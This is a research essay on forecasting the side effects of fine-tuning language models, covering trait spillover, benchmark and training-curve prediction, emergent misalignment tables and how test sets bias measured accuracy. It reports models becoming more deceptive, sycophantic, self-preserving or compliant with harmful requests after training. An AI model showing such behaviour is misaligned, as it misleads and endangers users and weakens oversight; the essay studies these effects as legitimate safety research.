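A language model acting as judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. For a score *s*, let *q* = (*s* + 0.5) / 101, which keeps *q* strictly between 0 and 1. A model's level of trait B is the average of log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) over the test questions, divided by the standard deviation of those values. The spillover from A to B is then

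*S*(A → B) = level of B after training towards A − level of B before.

The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. Before the division, a rise in the score from 50 to 59 adds 0.36, while a rise from 90 to 99 adds 2.04. A spillover of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation.

Spillover was usually much smaller than the intended effect. In the median run, the other traits changed on average 0.27 times as much as the target trait, ignoring direction. Runs with stronger training effects also had more spillover. "The model will learn the trait and otherwise change a little" therefore describes the average run fairly well, but with 23 other traits to measure, there are many chances for one to change more.

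### Predicting the side effects

Hunter and colleagues scored each forecasting method by its rank correlation with the measured spillover, across all pairs of different traits in all three models. These are the results for supervised fine-tuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | Higher of two spillovers picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | 76% |
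| A system prompt for the trait, on the same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average drift in the same model's other runs | 0.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best versions | about 0.35 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 | 62% |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's forecast of its own behaviour | 0.24 | 58% |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 | 56% |

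The last column is a rough conversion that assumes normally distributed shifts. Guessing would give 50%.

The drift forecast predicts how training towards risk-taking, for example, will affect honesty by averaging the changes in honesty when the same model was trained on each of the other traits. It ignores what the new training data is about, so it is equivalent to forecasting the base rate. It still easily beat Claude, which had been given the trait definitions and test questions. This result is the most revealing because it shows that much of the spillover did not depend on which trait the researchers were training. Whatever the trait, the finished Qwen model tended to claim sentience more, show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests.

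Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that made the model an assistant. As evidence, they found that Qwen's average drift across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between its base and finished models. This is useful for forecasting because a developer could compare the two models before any fine-tuning. But the comparison would show only which way the model tends to drift, and the correlation comes from one model.

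The comparison between Claude and the drift forecast was uneven, because Claude made one set of forecasts for all three models without seeing any experimental results, while the drift forecast needs about 20 earlier runs on the model in question. However, three runs on neutral data were enough to match Claude, and a system prompt, which requires no training, did considerably better.

Theories of generalization did not help Claude much. The researchers gave it eight to reason from, including that fine-tuning selects a persona and that it mostly teaches surface features such as tone and length. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly beat letting Claude reason as it liked. Repeating one of the versions without a theory gave correlations from 0.29 to 0.35, so small differences between theories mean little.

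When the researchers scored only the direction of the change, Claude was right 64% of the time and the models predicting themselves were right 60% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of skill, because guessing at random would be right half the time and always naming the more common direction might do better than that.

The forecast from human psychology had large errors. Claude assumed that models would change in line with known correlations between personality traits in people, such as the tendency of narcissistic people to score low on honesty and humility. The forecast did somewhat better, at 0.41, on the pairs with the strongest human evidence. But Claude predicted that training in cooperation would make models kinder, and they instead became less agreeable, less caring towards the user, and more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84. Training a model to sound certain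 lowered its agreeableness by 2.2 on average, when Claude had predicted almost no change.

Neither result is famous, though the first should worry anyone who fine-tunes a model to be more cooperative. A systematic study can find such failures without anyone looking for a striking story.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

These correlations don't estimate how often fine-tuning surprises people. If a set of runs had almost no side effects, a forecast of "little will change" would be right nearly every time, but the rank correlation of any forecast would be close to zero because only noise would be left to rank. A forecast can also have a high correlation and still be very wrong about a few results. To count surprises, the researchers would have needed probabilities for particular outcomes, such as "a 5% chance that cooperation training raises harmful compliance by more than 0.5".

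Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, so chance accounts for some of the unpredicted spillover. But chance can't explain most of the gap between Claude and the best method. A run on one model can't predict random variation in another model's run, so the correlation of 0.71 must come from effects that repeat. A perfect forecaster would therefore score at least 0.71, about twice Claude's score.

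The choice of traits and questions could have made the task easier or harder. The researchers removed questions whose sample answers also scored highly on unintended traits. This removed some of the most obvious spillover and probably made the rest harder to predict. But they kept pairs of traits that plainly belong together, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, and a forecaster gets credit for predicting those. It is hard to say which choice had the larger effect.

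The study also covers a kind of fine-tuning that few paying customers do, such as training a model on 50 displays of narcissism. Its results are good evidence about training that targets a model's character, but much weaker evidence about training for tasks like summarizing insurance claims.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of ordinary performance are far more accurate. *TuneAhead* predicts accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 24 measurements. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size and its share of near-duplicates, and ten come from the first 100 steps of training, such as how steadily the error falls. A statistical model fitted to past runs converts these measurements into a predicted score.

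The developers tested it on 370 runs that they had held out:

| Method | Typical error (points) | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the early training curve | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset measurements only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| ProxyLM, which uses results from smaller models | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| *TuneAhead* in full | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Extending the training curve predicted the scores on these runs with a typical error of 7.43 points and explained 81% of their variation. This implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so forecasting the average score every time would have given a typical error of about 17 points.

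The system correctly predicted a low score for one of the bad runs, which got 20.2%, worse than random guessing on a four-option test. The two main problems it flagged were unstable early training and a dataset full of duplicates and outliers. The developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step), adjusted other settings and cleaned the data, and the score rose to 48.7%. Damage to a model's general knowledge is a side effect of fine-tuning, so some side effects can be predicted too.

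A developer could use these forecasts to decide which runs to finish. To find runs that score 55% or more, they would fully train 36.1% of the held-out runs in *TuneAhead* and would keep 94.5% of the runs that reach that score. This would save 58.4% of the compute, even after counting the 100-step trials.

The accuracy depends on many past runs of the same model. With 400 runs on a Llama model instead of more than 1,300 on Qwen, the typical error was 5.02 points. The developers fitted a new predictor for each model and do not suggest that one predictor works for all models. The accuracy also depends on the 100 steps, since a forecaster with only the dataset measurements came within 3 points about half the time.

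### Forecasts of training curves

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 training runs from public logs. They showed forecasters the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. Their skill score compares a forecast's error with the error from repeating the last value shown, so repeating that value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

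On 150 fine-tuning runs, the best language models scored between 0.63 and 0.65, removing nearly two thirds of the error. The best method that used only the curve scored 0.55. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, which are noisier, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-only method scored 0.13. On runs that members of the public had uploaded, often with sparse records, the best score was 0.31.

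For fine-tuning, the predicted curve was the training loss. Predicting it well helps manage computing costs but gives little indication of how the model will behave elsewhere. In Betley and colleagues' experiment with US presidents, for example, accuracy jumped suddenly without a corresponding sudden change in the loss.

Even in this fairly predictable setting, forecasters struggled with the rare bad outcomes. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 similar ones that did not. Shortly before the failure, with 2% of the training budget still to go, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. With 10% to go, they did so 61% to 67% of the time. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the only monitor that caught at least half of the failures was a simple rule based on the same quantity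 they had used to identify many of those failures.

This partly supports the case for testing forecasters on surprises. A forecaster can score well on average on training curves and still give poor warning of failure, so any fair test needs enough failures to measure both. Zhao and colleagues also observe that researchers write up failures and reward curves least often, which may be one reason language models know so little about them.

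### Forecasts of misalignment

Chen and colleagues built their cases from 32 datasets. Each case is a question about whether training will increase a failure such as sycophancy. Ten datasets consisted of examples of one failure in one field, such as sycophantic business advice, and six contained correct answers on harmless subjects. The other 16 came from ordinary training data, with failure examples making up between none and half of each. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning usually causes in the same model.

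Because leading language models did little better than guessing, the researchers built a forecaster from four numbers:

1. how often the failure had increased in earlier runs
2. how consistently the dataset pushes towards that failure, as rated by a language model that reads it
3. the highest such rating for any failure, as a measure of general harmfulness
4. how often the model already shows the failure before training

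The forecaster was a simple statistical model, fitted to 2,336 cases from 12 weaker models and tested on five stronger models with new datasets. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it did not, it gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always predicting 22%, the share of test cases where the failure increased. Its error was therefore almost a quarter lower, which shows real skill, but it was still far from predicting outcomes reliably.

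GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers and ranked the cases nearly as well, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast of 22%. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, whereas the fitted model had learned from past results how high to set them.

Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match how it behaves in conversation. Some of the increases were less than one percentage point, but accuracy rose slightly when the researchers required an increase of at least two points. The 22% is not a base rate for commercial fine-tuning, because the researchers had put failures in most of the datasets.

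### Susceptibility by model and dataset

Domingues and colleagues did not test forecasts, but their measurements show how much a forecaster would have to know about the model. For each of their eight open models and eight bad behaviours, they reported the increase after training as a share of the largest increase possible:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always shows the behaviour. These are averages over the 13 datasets, all of which can induce emergent misalignment:

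| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Deception is the easiest of these behaviours to forecast. It rose in every model, though only slightly in the last one, and it changed the most of any behaviour for nine of the 13 datasets. But the models already deceived often before training, so the scores overstate the change. A model that starts at a rate of 60% and scores 0.4 ends at 76%, a rise of only 16 percentage points. Sycophancy depended much more on the model, and differed even between the two Gemma-3 models, whose overall scores were almost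 the same.

Results also varied by dataset. Training on sycophantic answers gave an overall score of 0.33 and invented facts gave 0.31, while incorrect financial advice had less than half that effect. Insecure code mainly increased discrimination, and wrong mathematics mainly increased deception. A forecaster who predicted "broad misalignment" for all of these datasets would be partly right each time but miss most of the detail.

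For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and found almost no increase in bad behaviour. Most people would have predicted this, and a collection of famous results would leave it out.

Other evidence conflicts on which facts a forecaster needs. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than the model or the type of failure, but in the table above, models trained on the same data fall at both ends of the scale. The difference probably comes from the choice of datasets. Chen and colleagues included harmless ones, so the dataset predicted much of the result. Domingues and colleagues' main comparison used only datasets known for causing trouble, so differences between models explained more of the variation.

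Model size is an uncertain guide too. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code, and 0.90 for medical data. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, and their most susceptible model, Ministral, has 14 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters and the largest model in the table has 70 billion. But a forecaster who concluded from the first study that small models are safe would have been badly wrong about Ministral.

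The extreme scores warrant some caution. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The fine-tuning method may have missed an important part of the network in 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one run.

### The value of past runs

The best forecasts in these studies used results from earlier training runs. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar past runs. This barely helped when the database held 17 runs, but it cut the error by 39% when the database held 1,726, because the larger database was more likely to contain a close match. Letting the models run code and search the literature helped much less.

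The gain depends on how similar the past runs are to the new one. One statistical predictor had a skill score of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same set of experiments. When the researchers removed those runs, the score fell to 0.28. A forecaster tested on slight variations of runs it has seen can therefore look much better than it would on a new kind of dataset. *TuneAhead*'s excellent results may also be partly due to such similarity.

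One model's result also seems to be a less reliable guide to other models' results when the effect is surprising. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find thousands of small datasets that cause an unrelated behaviour in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They asked three language models to pick each dataset's effect from a list, then fine-tuned five other models on the same data. The effect appeared in all five 84% of the time when all three language models had picked it correctly, and 53% of the time when all three had missed it. Trying the data on a small model first is still a useful check, but it is less reliable for the effects developers are least likely to expect.

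Correcting for selection bias changes the practical conclusion for some outcomes but not others. A developer with hundreds of past runs on the same model can predict a benchmark score to within a few points, which nobody would guess from the famous results. With a few thousand labelled cases, a developer can get a rough but calibrated probability that a dataset will worsen a known failure. For changes in a model's character, the best method is to train other models on the same data, and even that leaves much unexplained. Most people would make a forecast by reading the data and reasoning about it, which works poorly even on runs that nobody chose for surprise. The evidence from unselected runs is enough to justify Hunter and colleagues' recommendation to repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning, however harmless it looks.

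## How the source of the test cases changes measured accuracy

Three recent tests of whether language models can predict machine learning results report top accuracies of 77%, 77% and 82%. These similar figures are hard to compare because the cases came from conference papers, public leaderboards and experiments run for the tests, and each source was already missing different results before anyone made a forecast. Nearly all the cases test whether a change improves a score, so they are less relevant to side effects than the spillover forecasts are, but they show how much the choice of cases can change a forecaster's measured accuracy.

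### Cases from papers

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The forecaster reads descriptions of both ideas and predicts which one won on more benchmarks. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers, picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, which they describe as no better than guessing.

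An accuracy of 51.9% may understate a model's skill. Each pair was presented twice, with the order swapped, and counted as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. If a model were consistent on 80% of pairs and scored 51.9% overall, it would be right on about 65% of those consistent pairs.

Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language processing, with five researchers judging each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but this overstates human accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their answers on the same pairs.

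Researchers probably never published many of the hardest cases. Suppose that 40 of 100 promising ideas beat the existing method, and that researchers publish 36 of those 40 but only 4 of the 60 that lose. A forecaster who always predicts that the new idea will win would be right on 90% of the published comparisons but only 40% of all 100.

Wen and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that their system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. This is reassuring, but the check can only use losing ideas that were published. They also removed ties, pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and papers about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. Some published surprising null results are probably in these "rethinking" or "understanding" papers.

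They then tested the system on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 new ideas for prompting language models. After ties were removed, 33 comparisons with an existing method remained, and the system got 21 right (63.6%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result is consistent with both chance and the original 77%. Publication alone can't explain the apparent drop, because the system did about as well on these ideas as on the 45 published pairs on language processing.

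### Cases from leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by benchmark score. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner in 77.1% of the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The rule about swapped orders also applied here.

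A leaderboard leaves out most failed attempts, and Mule and colleagues also left out pairs of ideas with similar scores. They measured the gap between two ideas in standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores and kept only pairs with a gap of roughly one, two or three. The fine-tuned model was right on 71% of the pairs with the smallest gap and about 85% of the others, so adding pairs with even smaller gaps would probably lower its accuracy.

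GPT-5, however, did no better on wide gaps than on narrow ones, possibly because the fine-tuned model had learned to recognize newer methods, which tend to rank higher. Mule and colleagues did find that nearly all their trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps.

The same fine-tuned model did much worse on other collections. It scored 63.4% on pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied, and 45.7% on 705 new pairs. The new pairs came from papers published since 2024 in fields such as speech synthesis, with no minimum gap. GPT-5 scored 46.0% on them, so the small model's large lead disappeared. Subject, date and gap size all changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. But a 31-point drop with the same model is a good reason not to treat 77% as a general measure of how predictable research is.

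### Runs made for the purpose

Bansal and colleagues avoided published results by having language models propose and carry out new experiments. Three models each produced 12 ideas for each of eight old data-science competitions, 288 in all. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to make it worse. The bad ideas had to be ones that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. After dropping ideas with failed runs or missing predictions, the researchers analysed 269.

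The proposers often got the direction wrong. When asked for an improvement, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time and Kimi K3 only 52%. When asked to make the score worse, the three models accidentally improved it between 15% and 27% of the time.

This mixture determines what counts as a good score. Always predicting an improvement would be right for about 88% of Fable's attempts to improve the score, but for only about 43% of the whole collection. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of all the ideas, which shows skill on the mixed set even though always predicting an improvement would be right more often on Fable's attempts to improve the score.

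Opus had an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The other four models ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. For Opus, R² was 0.94 in a competition to detect toxic comments and 0.39 in one to identify dog breeds.

Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because each idea was run only once. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this chance error in a similar test. It took 1,173 experiments that people and language models had proposed while working on four research tasks, and asked other models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the earlier scores in the same attempt. It divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores. Predicting no change from the last score gave an error of 0.61. Repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each suggested that even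 a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these errors.

Measured accuracy depends on the information given to the forecaster as well as the cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on language models in nine research settings. In five of those settings, they compared Claude Opus 5's predictions with and without access to earlier experiments from the same setting. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.51 without the earlier experiments and 0.77 with them.

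Records from other settings usually helped too, but they can mislead. In one case, similar changes to the optimizer (the rule for updating a model's weights) had mostly improved results elsewhere, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018. The target setting already used a good optimizer of the same type, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus predicted that the result would worsen by 0.035.

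### Keeping only the largest changes

Bansal and colleagues found that all five models underestimated large changes. The line through Opus's predictions had a slope of 0.61, so when an idea changed the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus predicted a change of about 1.2 on average.

This groups the cases by outcome, as in Tichy's supermarket example, so even a calibrated forecaster would seem to underestimate the extremes. For a calibrated forecaster, the slope of this line equals R², because both equal the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes. With an R² of 0.49, the slope would be 0.49, lower than Opus's slope.

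We can also group the cases by forecast. When Opus predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations (R² divided by the slope, or 0.49 / 0.61). The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models. All five models underestimated the changes that turned out to be large, but they also exaggerated the changes they predicted.

Suppose someone now builds a test set from only the largest improvements. The table shows what would happen to a forecaster with Opus's slope and R² if the changes followed a normal distribution:

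| | All ideas | Improvements above 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual change | 0 | 2.37 |
| Average prediction | 0 | 1.45 |
| Typical error | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| R² | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Right direction | 75% | 99% |

Both columns use the same forecaster. R² drops sharply because the selected improvements are all about the same size, so there is little variation to predict, while the forecaster's random errors are as large as before. The typical error grows because the forecaster underestimates larger changes by more. A reader who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the forecaster has almost no ability to predict the size of an effect.

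The same selection makes the forecaster look nearly perfect at predicting direction. The effect is milder in the real data, where every model predicted direction more accurately when Bansal and colleagues left out changes smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. Selecting large results can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on what the score measures.

Selecting surprising results lowers measured accuracy more than selecting large changes, because a large change is not always surprising. In a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, adding a column that showed whether the giver's name was known raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations, close to the 2.96 that Opus had predicted. In the dog-breed competition, an idea meant to lower the score raised it by 1.00, when Opus had predicted a fall of 1.29. A set of large changes would include the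 pizza result, but a set of surprising results would leave it out and keep the dog-breed one, so accuracy on direction would fall too.

### Predictions of social science experiments

The closest precedent outside machine learning is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would after seeing each version of an experiment's material, and used the difference in its answers between versions as the predicted effect.

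The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covers a slightly different number of effects (476) and reports a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. In the *Nature* paper, correlations also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cut-off.

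This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just remembering results. It is weaker evidence about the file drawer (results that are never published), because a study unpublished at the cut-off may have appeared in a journal a year later. Accuracy also changed with the source of the cases. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments) with 606 effects, though still comparable to those for experts' pooled predictions.

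GPT-4's predictions correlated highly with the real effects, but Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were around twice as large. Testing against selectively published results could have hidden part of this error. For instance, if selection had inflated the recorded effects by half, predictions at twice the true size would have looked only a third too large.

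A single experiment found a similar result. For *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts of the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

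### Leakage of known results

Leakage occurs when a forecaster has access to the answer, for example because the result appeared in a language model's training data. Famous fine-tuning results are especially prone to leakage because people have described them in papers, news articles and forum posts. This can raise a language model's score on these cases, which would otherwise be lower because the results are surprising.

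Suppose every result on a famous list occurred, and a model gives 99% to the results it has memorized and 10% to the rest. If it has memorized half of them, its Brier score is about 0.41. A model that has memorized none and gives 36% to every result would get the same score. The second model is somewhat better at predicting results it hasn't memorized, but the score doesn't show this because memorization improves the first model's score.

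The prediction studies guard against leakage in different ways:

| Test | Main safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | At least one idea in each pair dates from after the model's training cut-off, and searches cover only earlier papers | The descriptions come from papers that report the results, so their wording may contain hints |
| Mule and colleagues | No idea appears in both training and test pairs, and descriptions omit names, years and results | The models date from 2025 and may have read the papers or leaderboards |
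| Bansal and colleagues | The experiments are new | The competitions are old, and models may know which methods did well |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The tasks are new, and the researchers keep them secret | Models may know of similar problems |
| Wang and colleagues | The forecaster never sees the outcome, and records from other settings exclude near-duplicates | Models may have read about similar changes |
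| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Studies that were not public by the training cut-off get a separate score | Models may know of earlier studies on the same question |

People can leak answers too. Wen and colleagues discarded three expert judgements because the expert had already read about both ideas.

Using an older model avoids leakage but also removes legitimate background knowledge. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 51.9% to 77%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI research. A model whose training data predates emergent misalignment may likewise lack the background in modern fine-tuning needed for a fair test of what can be predicted.

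Newer models are also harder to check. Hewitt explains in a Stanford University article (2025) that their training data include more recent studies and that some models can now search the web. Hewitt suggests that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

Another possible check is to compare versions of a model trained before and after a study came out. A sudden rise in accuracy on that study would suggest leakage, but the later version may also be a better forecaster. Comparing their accuracy on studies that could not have been in either version's training data would help distinguish the two explanations.

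## How a fair test set could be built

A fair test set needs ordinary results as well as surprising ones, but a designer could add any number of ordinary ones. Suppose a laboratory adds 9,000 trivial runs to the earlier example of 1,000, such as training models on recipes and checking that they write recipes, and everyone forecasts them perfectly. The Brier score of forecaster B, who could recognize a risky group of datasets, falls from 0.034 to 0.0034, although B has become no better at forecasting. A designer can therefore make fine-tuning look as predictable as they like by adding trivial runs, or unpredictable by keeping only surprises.

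Comparing forecasters with a baseline helps, but a poorly chosen baseline brings the problem back. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two small islands, one warm and one cold, where predicting the weather is impossible. The best anyone can do is draw each forecast at random from the island's usual range of temperatures. Such forecasts have no skill, yet when they pooled the islands and calculated three standard measures in the usual way, all three showed skill, and the apparent skill grew with the difference between the islands' climates.

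The same thing would happen in a test that pooled 100 runs on harmful data, half of which made the model broadly harmful, with 100 runs on recipes, none of which did. A forecaster who says 50% for all the harmful data and 0% for the recipes scores 0.125. Always forecasting the pooled rate of 25% scores 0.188, so the forecaster seems to remove a third of the error despite being unable to tell one harmful dataset from another. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each group against its own base rate, which would show that this forecaster has no skill on the harmful data.

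### Which experiments should count

Missing runs are easiest to spot in a grid planned beforehand. Hunter and colleagues chose their traits, training methods and models in advance, so anyone can count the runs and check that the set is complete. But the designer decides what goes into the grid, and 24 personality traits will give a different base rate from 24 office tasks. The designer can also set the mixture of outcomes, as Bansal and colleagues did when they asked for half of their ideas to make the score worse. A grid therefore shows how predictable its own runs are, and other people have to judge how closely their runs resemble those in the grid.

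Another option is to include every run in a laboratory's logs. This is closer to what developers do, but logs need a lot of cleaning. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, Zhao and colleagues found 47,929 listed models, read the training records of 4,503, and kept 232 test runs. Their rules required a known planned length, visible settings and enough logged points. They also allowed at most two repeats of the same settings, which is a sensible limit on padding. Rules that look neutral can still remove unusual results. For example, the main test sets included only runs that finished, so the researchers had to collect failed runs separately. Logs also mostly record training loss and rewards, so researchers have to question a model trained on bird names to learn whether it now answers as if it were the 19th century.

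A test could instead include every run that a researcher thought worth a forecast. Social scientists already do something similar on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies and other people forecast the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Nobody would ask people to forecast 9,000 recipe runs, so this rule would keep the test set from being padded with them. It also selects runs before anyone knows the results, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. But researchers will tend to post questions they find hard, so the scores will make fine-tuning as a whole look less predictable than it is.

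The right class of datasets depends on what the score is for. A company that screens its customers' datasets should sample from those datasets. To test the claim that safety researchers can't predict generalization, the best choice is probably a grid of narrow datasets that researchers judged worth forecasting before anyone trained on them. That would leave out the recipes without selecting datasets by their results. People will still disagree about what belongs in the grid, so anyone who publishes a score should name the class it describes.

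### Complete logs and registered forecasts

Keeping a complete log costs little money but takes discipline, because people have to record the dull runs and the failures too. Marin, an open laboratory that trains language models in public, documents its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works, and files all its experiments as GitHub issues. But people curate its *Selected Experiment Reports* page by hand, and the page includes only experiments with at least one run or report. Taking test cases from that page instead of the full record would reintroduce a mild publication filter.

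A log doesn't show what anyone expected, so forecasters should also register their predictions before the results exist. The survey about insecure code came close to this, but the team already had the results and chose which ones to ask about.

Registration needs protection against later changes. Zhao and colleagues froze their main test sets with content hashes before they evaluated any model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any edit to the file changes the code. A research group could publish the hash of its forecasts and test questions on the first day and release the files after training. This would prove that nobody had altered them, without revealing the questions early.

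The main drawbacks are the time forecasters must spend and the missing results. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for only 66 of the 100 projects. Suppose, for illustration, that six of those 66 were surprising. The share of surprising results among all 100 could then be anywhere from 6% to 40%, depending on the missing 34. A fine-tuning test should therefore list every registered run, including those that crashed or that nobody finished.

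Recruiting the panel may be easier than it sounds. On the prediction platform, people with expertise in a study's field did not make more accurate forecasts, and people who were more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate. If the same is true for fine-tuning, the panel need not be limited to the few people who have published on emergent misalignment. It may well not be true, since social science experiments are much easier for an outsider to imagine.

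### Matching surprises with ordinary runs

Someone with a list of famous surprises can pair each one with an ordinary run that used a similar dataset, model and set of test questions. For example, a run trained on insecure code would be paired with one trained on secure code, and a run trained on archaic bird names with one trained on modern names. The scorer then counts how often a forecaster gives the surprising run the higher chance of a surprise, with ties counting as half.

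Pairing each surprising result with an ordinary one takes little extra work, because ten surprises need only ten more runs and the original papers often include suitable ones as controls. Pairing also removes the advantage of blind exaggeration. Forecaster C, who says 90% for everything, scores 50%, the same as guessing. Forecaster B scores 87% if the partners are random ordinary runs from the 1,000.

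But B's advantage depends on how close the match is. If each partner comes from the same risk group as the surprise, B gives both runs the same probability and also drops to 50%, even though recognizing the risky group is a real skill. With a loose match, a forecaster may do well just by picking whichever dataset looks stranger. The best design would use one close and one loose partner for each surprise and report the two results separately.

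The designer should choose partners for the famous results by their data, without looking at the partners' results, and keep any that turn out to be surprising too. Matched pairs can't measure the base rate of surprises or calibration, because the designer has fixed the share of surprises at about half. They are a good way to use the famous results, but they can't replace a sample from a defined class.

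### Random sampling with weights

A test can contain a large share of surprises and still measure predictability if the scorer knows each run's chance of inclusion. The scorer gives each run a weight *w* equal to 1 divided by that chance, and calculates

weighted Brier score = sum of *w* × (forecast − outcome)² / sum of *w*.

Suppose the test keeps all 50 surprises from the 1,000 runs and a random 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. Each surprise gets a weight of 1 and each sampled ordinary run a weight of 10. B's squared errors add up to 24.18 on the surprises and 9.71 on all the ordinary runs, so the 95 sampled runs should contribute about 0.97. Without weights, B's expected score is (24.18 + 0.97) / 145, or 0.17. With weights, it is (24.18 + 10 × 0.97) / 1,000, or 0.034, which matches B's score on all 1,000 runs.

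| Forecaster | All 1,000 runs | Sample of 145, no weights | Sample of 145, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5% for every run) | 0.0475 | 0.31 | 0.0475 |
| B (40% or 1.1%) | 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.034 |
| C (90% for every run) | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Forecasters should know that each case is scored as if it were a random run from the whole class. Otherwise they may notice that a third of the sample is surprising and raise their probabilities of a surprising result to match.

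According to *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022), weighting by the inverse of the selection probability removes the bias but adds variance. B's weighted score would typically be off by about 0.004, depending mainly on how many of B's false alarms the sample included. A plain random sample of 145 runs would include only about seven surprises and have a typical error of about 0.009.

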